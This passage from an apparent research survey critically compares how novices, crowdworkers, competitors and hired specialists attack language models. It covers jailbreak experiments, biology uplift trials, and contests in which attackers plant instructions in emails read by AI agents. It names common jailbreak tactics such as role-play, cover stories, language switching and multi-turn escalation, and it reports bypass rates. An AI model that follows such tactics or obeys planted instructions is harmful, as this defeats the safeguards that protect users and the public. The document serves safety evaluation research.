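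It is unclear from the numbers whether the prompts improved. Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. But more editing gives a participant more chances to succeed, and writing personas leaves less time for editing, so this pattern could appear even if personas made no difference. A successful prompt may also be nothing like what the imagined person would type.

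### Who does the imagining

If practitioners base ordinary users on themselves, hiring decisions affect which users they simulate. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, contractors, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most employees who do this work have limited proficiency in language, culture, history, law or ethics.

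Some employers recruit the kind of user they want to simulate. One contractor told Ren and colleagues that his company looks for aggressive "high-quality users" and places them among its professional testers to act as attackers. Other practitioners tried to take the user's perspective themselves, but few drew on any research about users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, practitioners named teenagers, people who are quick to believe others, and "only consumers" of a shopping platform. Ren and colleagues call these answers vague and inconsistent. The answers may differ partly because the practitioners were testing different products.

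Managers' instructions can exclude some users from a test. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The list specified the forbidden output but not who might ask for it. The same expert recalled a manager telling testers to avoid tricks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. That instruction excludes users who copy a jailbreak from a forum, although such material still helped in FAR.AI's tests. Another interviewee thought that testers who know how a model was trained concentrate on weaknesses suggested by that knowledge, which an outside user wouldn't have.

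Testing also tends to come late, when fixing a serious flaw is expensive. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described it happening just before release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a contractor's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Even skilled testers make poor stand-ins for a determined attacker if their employer wants them to lose. These are individual accounts, some from people whom earlier interviewees had recommended, so they can't show how common such pressure is.

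Groups also differ in time and money. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies described red-teaming lasting six or seven months before release, so any difference in what the two groups find could come from time rather than skill. Outsiders can't work out which group finds more for the money either, because the organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost but not what experts cost, and none published a complete figure. Academics face their own constraints. One participant in the dataset study said that OpenAI had banned his laboratory from its API after flagging the lab's red-teaming as a breach of its terms.

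### "Security theater" and the replies

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting a practice as loosely defined as red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of safety that reassures people without protecting them much. But they accept that companies may red-team effectively in private, and they found that all six exercises they examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

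The researchers complain that the public can't tell how much protection a red-teaming exercise provides. None of the six exercises they examined led a company to withhold its model, and only half resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour. Some of the papers they surveyed assume an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with the training data. They propose a list of questions for organisers, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's and what blind spots the team might have.

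Microsoft's red team replied to these and other sceptics by describing its own work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). For each operation, the team records an "Actor", the person the testers are emulating. The actor may be hostile, such as a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team considers the accidental failure probably worse, even when the output is identical, and thinks most safety research neglects it. It also brings in subject experts to judge answers in fields such as medicine, which the academics in the dataset study had not done.

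This answers part of the criticism, because naming the actor lets a reader know whom a test was about. However, the actors in their five case studies are two "adversarial users", a scammer, a distressed user and an average user. These labels mostly describe intent, with little indication of skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues do address skill when they advise testers to try simple techniques first, because real attackers tend to use them. They don't report whether recording an actor changed what their testers found, and a company's selected examples couldn't establish that anyway.

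At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, organisers required participants to show that a model was statistically likely to violate its own documentation, rather than submit a single bad reply. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, called this a step in the right direction. The stricter rule makes a reported failure more believable, but it doesn't identify which users would encounter it.

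Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They value prompting but want red-teamers to also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. They object that the public can test only finished systems. Earlier involvement would give people outside the industry some say in which users a test should represent.

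Neither the critics nor the defenders have measured whether imagining a particular user produces better tests. Researchers could find out by giving two similar teams the same product and the same number of hours, but giving only one team a description of the user. They could then compare both teams' prompts with those of real people who fit the description.

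## Experiments with human novices and experts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gave 92 novices and experts the same forbidden request and compared the results. The target model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the prompts participants wrote may be more relevant today.

### The 92-person experiment

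The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed those who answered 5 or below as novices and the rest as experts, and balanced the sample at 46 of each. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, while the other half had to write theirs without AI. This two-by-two design produced four groups of 23 and let the researchers examine expertise and AI help separately.

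All participants received an explanation of jailbreaking, without examples, and then the same seed query, which asked for help creating a believable fake news story. Their task was to get the most detailed answer possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but each had to be a separate conversation.

Human annotators scored every response from 0 to 3: 0 for a refusal, 1 for an uninformative answer, 2 for a general one and 3 for a detailed one. Each participant then received two scores:

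maximum gain = the highest score among the participant's tries

accumulated success = the sum of the scores from all the participant's tries

Someone who scores 0, 0 and 3 and then stops has a maximum gain and an accumulated success of 3, while someone who gets ten uninformative answers, each scoring 1, has a maximum gain of 1 and an accumulated success of 10. Maximum gain is closer to what an attacker cares about, since one detailed answer is usually enough. Yu and colleagues added accumulated success to identify people who succeeded in several different ways, but it also rewards anyone who keeps going.

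Novices and experts differed most clearly in how they began. Of the 46 novices, 39 sent the request directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these attempts failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Yu and colleagues think the experts skipped the plain request because they already knew the model would refuse it.

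Nearly all the experts imitated known jailbreaks, often reusing their keywords. The paper gives the number who did so as 41, or 95.3 per cent, but 41 of 46 is 89.1 per cent. The printed percentage would fit 41 of 43. Novices came up with some of the same strategies on their own, and their prompts were more varied. One approach, new to the researchers, presented the request as a way of protecting someone from harm, and every participant who used it got at least one detailed answer. The researchers suggest that familiarity with existing jailbreaks had narrowed the experts' ideas. That is plausible, but they judged the variety by reading and sorting the prompts rather than by measuring it.

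Experts were still more successful. They reached scores of 2 and 3 more often and generally had higher totals, while some novices never got past a refusal. According to the paper's abstract, users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". People in both groups did succeed, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that expertise made no difference.

Access to ChatGPT helped less than one might expect. Of the 46 participants who had access, nine asked it to write the whole prompt, and it refused. Others had more success asking it to help with part of the task or reword their own draft. One participant gave ChatGPT the target's replies so it could revise its next attempt, which is roughly how many automated attacks work.

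### Which differences hold up

Yu and colleagues report one significance test, and it concerns AI help rather than expertise. They found no significant difference in maximum gain between people who worked alone and people who had help (p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1). This p-value doesn't match the printed test statistic, −1.4373, which corresponds to about 0.15 in an ordinary two-sided test and about 0.08 in a one-sided test. The one-sided result would have been significant at their threshold. If the statistic is right, the groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss a true difference that small more often than not, so the result is weak evidence that AI help is useless.

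The researchers didn't run a statistical test on the difference between novices and experts. The paper reports the scores only in charts, but it gives counts for the opening moves, which makes them easier to check. The shares who asked directly were 85 and 24 per cent, a gap of 61 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 45 to 77. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

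The reason the experts scored higher is less clear. Participants had unlimited tries, so both scores depend on persistence as well as skill. The 92 participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each. If every try had a 20 per cent chance of drawing a detailed answer, whoever wrote it, someone who made 5 tries would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who made 15 would have a 96 per cent chance. If the experts were more interested in jailbreaking and tried for longer, they would have scored higher even with prompts no better than the novices'.

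The labels are also rough. Someone who chose 5 was labelled a novice and someone who chose 6 an expert, although the two might know the same things. Few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so the experiment can't show how professional red-teamers behave. Yu and colleagues reply that the groups behaved differently, so the ratings must have captured something real. This is fair, but the ratings may have captured confidence as well as knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of 41 people in a security contest, measured experience with AI more concretely, by asking participants how many security challenges they had solved with it.

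The experiment used only one request, which further limits its findings. Asking for a fake news story or recognising one takes no specialist knowledge, so the experiment compares levels of adversarial skill but not domain expertise. The researchers also supplied the wording of the request, so the 39 novices who asked directly sent something close to what they had just been given. Their messages show that novices are willing to ask openly, but not how they would phrase a request of their own.

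For people who design tests, the order of events may matter more than the scores. AILuminate's naive persona asks straightforwardly, and most of these novices did begin that way. But after a few refusals, many of them were inventing cover stories. A naive query is therefore a reasonable model of a novice's first attempt and a poor one of the tenth. (The participants did know that they were supposed to be jailbreaking something, and a real user might have given up or gone to a search engine.)

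Later papers sometimes overstate what the experiment showed. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) cites it as evidence that people with limited technical background can learn to write effective jailbreaks. Some of the novices did write them, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's skill before and after practice.

### Comparisons on newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a current model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. In their own experiment, a language model carried out the attacks and only its instructions changed. Across 22,500 attacks, the model succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. People may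 not respond to instructions in the same way, but the result is still a good reason not to compare a crowd in one exercise with specialists in another, because the two groups probably received different instructions.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that jailbreaks that experts assembled succeeded more often than random combinations of the same components on every model tested. However, this compares ways of building an attack rather than groups of people.

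Novices would probably do worse today than they did against GPT-3.5. In a recent experiment, ordinary persuasion, which takes no technical skill, still worked on most of the models. But its effects were markedly weaker than in the same researchers' earlier work on older models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication. If safeguards now stop most cover stories that novices make up but specialists can still get past them, the gap between novices and experts has grown since 2024, though nobody seems to have measured it.

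### What uplift trials measure

Novices also take part in uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance. In the maritime museum, a jailbreak test would count how often visitors get the chatbot to reveal a quiz answer. An uplift trial would give half the visitors the chatbot and the other half only a printed guide, then compare their quiz results. The chatbot could reveal answers constantly without raising anyone's score, either because the guide contains the same facts or because visitors can't tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of refusals in biology, also distinguishes between whether a model withholds information and whether its help changes what people can do.

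Most of these trials concern biology, where the worry is that a model could substitute for expert training. Early trials were small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, but Anthropic's in-house trials of Claude models in 2025 contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

In a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but none of the differences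 in task success was statistically significant across all participants. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models greatly helped novices with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. The tasks were dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The 57 novices answered difficult questions or completed coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for those with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report that those with models were 4.16 times more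 accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds.

The novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these sets. Some of the advantage could come from the extra time. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, which suggests that participants weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

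Both findings raise the question of whether novices know what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know which follow-up question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions. In the laboratory trial, though, prior biology experience made no significant difference to how much the models helped. The researchers could check this on only one task, among people who all had little experience, so they could easily have missed a real effect. If the suggestion is right, a tester who labels an expert's question as a novice's has unintentionally given the simulated user more domain expertise than a novice would have.

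Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a third trial, which tested Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Twenty people had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using a rival open model, Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

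Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that. Uplift is a comparison with what people can do without the model, and the trial had no group working with the internet alone. It also had only ten people per model, which is very few. One non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true share of non-zero scores anywhere from almost nothing to about 45 per cent.

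The three trials also recruited quite different novices:

| Trial | Who counted as a novice | Experience with language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | No more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant techniques; half came from biological fields | Four-hour training course for everyone | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments; most had technical backgrounds | Some had evaluated models, and some were expert red-teamers | Internet only |
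| Reflection AI | Non-technical education, at undergraduate level or below | Not stated | Another model |

Only Reflection AI's group excludes people with a technical education, which makes it narrower than STREAM's example of a novice. The red-teamers in the second trial were novices in biology but experts at getting around safeguards.

### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues state in the abstract of their trial paper that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, the same figure is the share who gave "no indication of difficulty". This is a weaker claim, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

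The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. The suggested topics included when they felt stuck and when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, but none of the questions was about refusals. A language model then labelled the notes, and one of its labels was for trouble with safeguards. The percentages reported for participants with access to models are consistent with a total of 77, which is more than the 57 people in the study, so some participants were probably counted more than once. Another label, "LLM refusal", appears for 22 per cent of the group without access to models, so either the labelling was unreliable or the label meant something other than a model refusing to answer.

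Participants might also have had little trouble for ordinary reasons. Many of the questions were about laboratory troubleshooting and could have come from a legitimate researcher. Participants could switch between several models, so a refusal from one was only a minor obstacle. When the researchers gave the longest task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. Some participants already knew how to deal with refusals. Zhang and colleagues infer that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. The trial suggests that safeguards rarely frustrated these participants enough for them to mention it, but it can't show how a novice with an openly malicious request would fare.

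The other two trials provide even less information about safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters. Reflection AI reports its participants' scores but not how often the models refused them. In a separate test with the BioTIER benchmark, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of plainly worded high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 per cent. The nine Beam users who scored zero may have run into refusals, received poor answers, or received good answers that they didn't know how to use. The scores alone don't show which of these happened, and a developer would respond differently to each.

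## What crowds, competitors and hired specialists actually type

The largest records of what attackers type come from paid crowds, competitions and hired specialists. These records contain far more text than the 92-person experiment, but each organiser chose its own instructions, payment and target models.

### Crowdworkers paid by the conversation

Anthropic published 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke its early models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly", be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation, and gave them a few example topics. After every message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more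 harmful one.

Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The instructions had asked for four, so this is a poor guide to how long people would continue without that instruction. Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 conversations by topic, and the five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious code, although the models' training data included some code.

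Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations they completed, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a one-line template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, changing the letter and the group each time. These prompts are short and direct because of how the job paid, so they don't show how unskilled people write when they actually want the answer.

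About 50 workers wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks in the dataset, an average of some 620 conversations each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing harmful replies. The collection is a poor sample of novices, since someone on their 600th conversation has probably had more practice than most of the self-rated experts in the 92-person experiment.

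The researchers had also attacked the models, and found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well. They say this type of attack is missing from the crowd's data, which suggests that insiders find things a crowd doesn't. But reviewers tagged only about 3 per cent of the conversations, so a few such attacks could have gone unnoticed. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know the workers' domain expertise, so they couldn't tell whether those who asked about weapons or drugs knew enough to judge the answers. Workers rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful. When other people rated a sample of the same conversations, agreement was poor to fair.

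### Two exercises at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker conference attacked models from eight organisations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Not all of them were hackers, as the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, mention 220 students flown in by one of the organisers. Participants worked on set challenges, such as getting a model to claim that it was a licensed therapist. They and the models exchanged nearly 165,000 messages in over 17,000 conversations. That is an average of between nine and ten messages per conversation, of which the participant probably typed about five.

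OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' conclusion that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. Participants asked the model to play a role or write a story, or wrote as if they were an authority on the subject. The organisers add that users could accidentally lead a model to a false or biased answer in the same way.

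If they are right, a successful prompt is weak evidence of its writer's skill. However, some of the challenges involved factual errors and bias, where there is often no refusal to get past. Some of the models also had little safety training. Ordinary prompting would probably do worse against a model trained to refuse.

In the 2024 exercise, which had different rules, a panel paid cash bounties to participants who showed that the documentation of OLMo, an open model, needed correcting (*To Err is AI*, 2024). The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote for CSET that asking outright for dangerous biological information failed, but switching between languages and output formats worked. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English.

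The winning entry used much plainer prompts. The winner posed as a lawyer and asked for summaries of laws that didn't exist, which the model readily invented. The judges wanted 20 prompts, so the winner added 12 to the original eight by changing the imaginary documents. Most of the skill was in knowing that language models invent things and working out where that would do harm. Anyone who saw only the prompts could easily think a naive user had written them.

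The rules of an event seem to affect what people type at least as much as who the people are. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared six collections of conversations, including both DEF CON exercises and several sets of chats with the general public. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON exercises, even though they drew on the same community. The difference in conversation length was 0.45 on a scale from 0, where neither collection tends to have longer conversations, to 1, where one always does. The target models had also changed, so the rules may not account for all of the difference.

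### How instructions choose the topic

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested how closely an organiser can steer testers. They collected 8,360 conversations using instructions with up to five parts. Each tester was told which rule to break, how adversarial to be (low, medium or high) and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Testers then chose a topic and, for hate speech and stereotypes, attacked a specified demographic group.

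The adversariality setting mainly controls effort rather than skill. At the highest level, testers could beg, threaten or trick the chatbot in any way they could think of, but that freedom doesn't give a novice an expert's knowledge of what works. The published results compare demographic groups rather than levels of adversariality, so it is unclear how much the setting changed what people typed.

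The instructions clearly did change the topics. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources and sorted them into 20 clusters by similarity:

| Source | Most common clusters |
|---|---|
| STAR | Gender bias (25%), racism (16%), medicine (14%) |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Help with malicious acts (21%), creative writing and sexual content (16%), crime (15%) |
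| DEF CON 2023 | Refusals and AI training (18%), personal data (13%), passwords (12%) |
| Real chats that users flagged | Advice (30%), software and images (13%), refusals and AI training (11%) |

Weidinger and colleagues point out that none of the red-teaming collections fully overlaps with the real chats. Only 0.4 per cent of the flagged chats were in the cluster for help with malicious acts, compared with 21 per cent of the crowdworkers' conversations. But the flagged chats also represent malicious use poorly, because users flag replies they dislike, and someone who has just received help with a fraud has no reason to complain.

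STAR also matched people to topics. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their fields but didn't write the attacks, so STAR doesn't show how domain experts type. It assigned half of the attacks on demographic groups to members of the targeted group. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations and other testers in 29 per cent, not a significant difference. Members' experience of the stereotypes may still have made their attacks more realistic, which the success rate doesn't measure.

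Group membership made a clearer difference to judging. In the paper's main table, annotators from the targeted group saw a violation in 45 per cent of conversations and other annotators in 39 per cent, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 30.

### What ordinary users come up with

People also use jailbreak tactics when nobody has asked them to attack a model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public collections of real chats for these tactics. It took single-turn conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful replies. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, such as adding a disclaimer or hiding the request in a joke. It found 105,438 instances, which were then grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics.

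This is good evidence that people use a wide range of tactics on their own initiative, but weaker evidence that novices invent them, because the logs don't record anyone's skill. The chat prompts contained 6.26 tactics on average, close to the 6.57 in a set of published jailbreak templates. Many users pasting in templates would produce roughly this average, but so could users writing elaborate prompts themselves.

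A sample of Anthropic's crowd data averaged only 1.77 tactics per prompt, but comparing it with the real chats is unfair to the crowdworkers. The researchers had already discarded the real chats that failed to draw a harmful reply, whereas the crowd's prompts came from a general sample. The counts also depend on GPT-4, which the researchers told to look for new tactics as well as known ones.

*RICoTA* (2025) is a smaller example, which uses 609 screenshots that members of a South Korean forum posted of their conversations with a social chatbot called Lee Luda. Some had tried to "tame" the chatbot, meaning to shape its replies to their preferences. Nobody hired these users, but they were keen enough to join a forum about the chatbot, and they probably posted their more striking results.

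Creo and colleagues, by contrast, found that jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. Successful attempts were slightly longer. They argue that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated attacks become in practice.

That conclusion depends on an odd definition of a jailbreak. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the text from both sides scored above a threshold for toxicity, whatever the user wanted. This definition includes an exchange of crude jokes but excludes a polite request that succeeds in getting help with fraud. Toxic messages are also common in everyday use. In *WildChat* (2024), one of the six collections, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46 per cent of users' messages. The result is therefore mostly about offensive conversation and doesn't show that skilled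 attackers have reached a limit.

### Hired specialists and long conversations

The best-known collection of specialists' prompts comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues used experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. They attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Up to three testers worked independently on each of 240 forbidden requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

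The researchers also ran six automated attacks. The last column counts a request as answered if any of the six succeeded:

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract contrasts human success rates above 70 per cent with single-digit rates for automated attacks. That contrast holds for LAT and CYGNET, but the human rate was well below 70 per cent against RR, and the automated rate was well above single digits against DERTA. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

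A larger problem is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the number of turns. The testers could hold long conversations, adjust to each reply and change the model's temperature, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. Of the successful human attacks on these requests, 91.62 per cent took more than one turn. The museum's curator would face the same handicap as the automated attacks if she had only one question to get the quiz answer, however much she knew.

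The study also had no novice group. If novices with 30 minutes and unlimited turns had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, most of the gap would be due to the format, whereas a 10 per cent success rate would make skill the better explanation. An experiment could settle this by giving novices and experts the same requests and limiting half of each group to a single message. Li and colleagues caution that their results don't show that human red-teaming is superior.

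Conversation length is a poor sign of expertise unless the testers had the same instructions. The published collection contains 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations, or about 5.4 prompts each, which looks longer than the typical crowdworker's conversation. But STAR's testers averaged 16.4 turns, most likely because their instructions encouraged 10 to 15.

The specialists also asked for things plainly. Each tester named one main tactic for each successful attack, and it was a direct request about a third of the time overall and just over half the time against DERTA. Most attacks took several turns, so the request may have come after some preparation. Even so, a tester who assumes that experts always disguise their requests would miss many of these attacks.

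In a separate test, the researchers took a model trained to remove its hazardous biological knowledge and asked the red-teamers to recover that knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. After 240 hours in total, the red-teamers had recovered answers to 51.2 per cent of 43 questions. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need knowledge of the field to recover highly technical information. That is plausible, but the questions may have been harder just because the model had lost some of the knowledge.

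### Automation on Crucible

Crucible is an online platform where people try to extract secrets from protected models or misuse the tools connected to them. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for manual ones. Only 5.2 per cent of users automated their attacks.

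These success rates are percentages of user-challenge pairs, so a user who solved a challenge on the 600th attempt counted as one success. Only 1.97 per cent of individual prompts succeeded. The 5.2 per cent also appears to refer to pairs rather than users, because automation featured in 347 of about 6,600 pairs, a total based on the average of 3.96 challenges tried per user.

Persistence could explain the whole gap, as in the 92-person experiment. An automated session averaged 472.5 attempts and a manual one 8.0. If every attempt had the same 1.97 per cent chance of success, the manual session would succeed about 15 per cent of the time and the automated one almost always. This calculation exaggerates the effect of persistence, because real attempts aren't independent and some challenges were nearly impossible.

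The labels make this harder to work out. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to help sort the rest. The "automated" label therefore partly reflects how many requests a session contained. The researchers accept that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

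The kind of person who automates may matter too. Someone who writes a script to attack a chatbot probably knows more about programming than the average visitor and cares more about winning. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user also worked by hand, and may have found the idea that way before using a script to try variations. Crucible provided example code, so automating wasn't very hard, but users still chose whether to use it.

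Mulla and colleagues point to another kind of selection: people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes. Automation should therefore be used on harder challenges, which would lower its overall success rate, so this selection is unlikely to explain the gap. The number of attempts seems the best explanation, with users' skill and motivation contributing an unknown amount. To measure the effect of automation itself, the platform could give a working script to a random half of its users and allow everyone the same number of attempts.

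### Prizes and newer models

Competitions reward particular kinds of prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The winning prompts would have been short even if the people who wrote them normally wrote at length.

Other contests encourage reuse. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), 65 teams tried to extract secrets from defended models, and 35 succeeded at least once. Only 30 per cent of the opening messages were distinct, and far fewer were distinct when compared by their first 20 characters alone. Competitors evidently sent the same text many times or made small changes to it.

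*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, among other things. One attack template, with a slot for any harmful task, worked on between 45 and 58 per cent of the forbidden behaviours on three Gemini models. Attackers who are paid for each success have little reason to write something original after finding a template like that.

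Recent competitions mostly target agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. Attackers planted instructions in material for an agent to read, such as an email, and had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates across models ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

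These records are a poor guide to what chatbot users type, because the attacker isn't the user. The competitors also saw the earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, information real attackers often wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. On Crucible, too, one user made more than a sixth of all attempts. An average prompt from such a collection may mostly reflect a few people's habits.

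Gray Swan, which organises the contest, held further rounds on newer models up to August 2026 and has since begun a larger three-week bounty for attacks on agents, according to Reflection AI. The public sees little of what competitors type. From the first contest, the researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They shared the full data with government institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it means that anyone who builds an expert persona from public examples will be imitating older or weaker attacks.

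### Which differences are well supported

The table compares naive queries with expert probes, which here means prompts from people with high adversarial skill. Most of the collections record little about domain expertise. The crowd figures are only a rough substitute for naive queries, because some crowdworkers had a lot of practice.

| Feature | Naive queries and crowd prompts | Expert probes | Strength of the evidence |
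|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Usually asks openly | Usually starts with a known technique | Well supported, but only by the 92-person experiment, which used one request |
| Reuse of known material | Varied improvisation, but also templates when pay rewards speed | Frequent copying and repeated openings | Fairly well supported; confounded by pay in competitions |
| Number of turns | Mostly one to four among Anthropic's crowdworkers | About five prompts per successful Scale AI attack | Confounded by instructions and by selecting only successes |
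| Message length | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Confounded by pay and instructions |
| Tactics per prompt | About 1.8 in crowd data | About 6.3 in real chats, whose writers' skill is unknown | Confounded by selection |
| Topic | Discrimination, hate speech and violence in crowd data | Whatever the contest or client sets | Confounded by instructions |
| Number of attempts | Often few | Often many, with a small group making most of them | Confounded by pay, time and selection |
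| Success rate | Lower | Higher | Direction fairly well supported; size confounded by time, turns and attempts |
| Technical precision | Rarely measured | Rarely measured | Too little evidence |

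## Having a language model write prompts as a given persona

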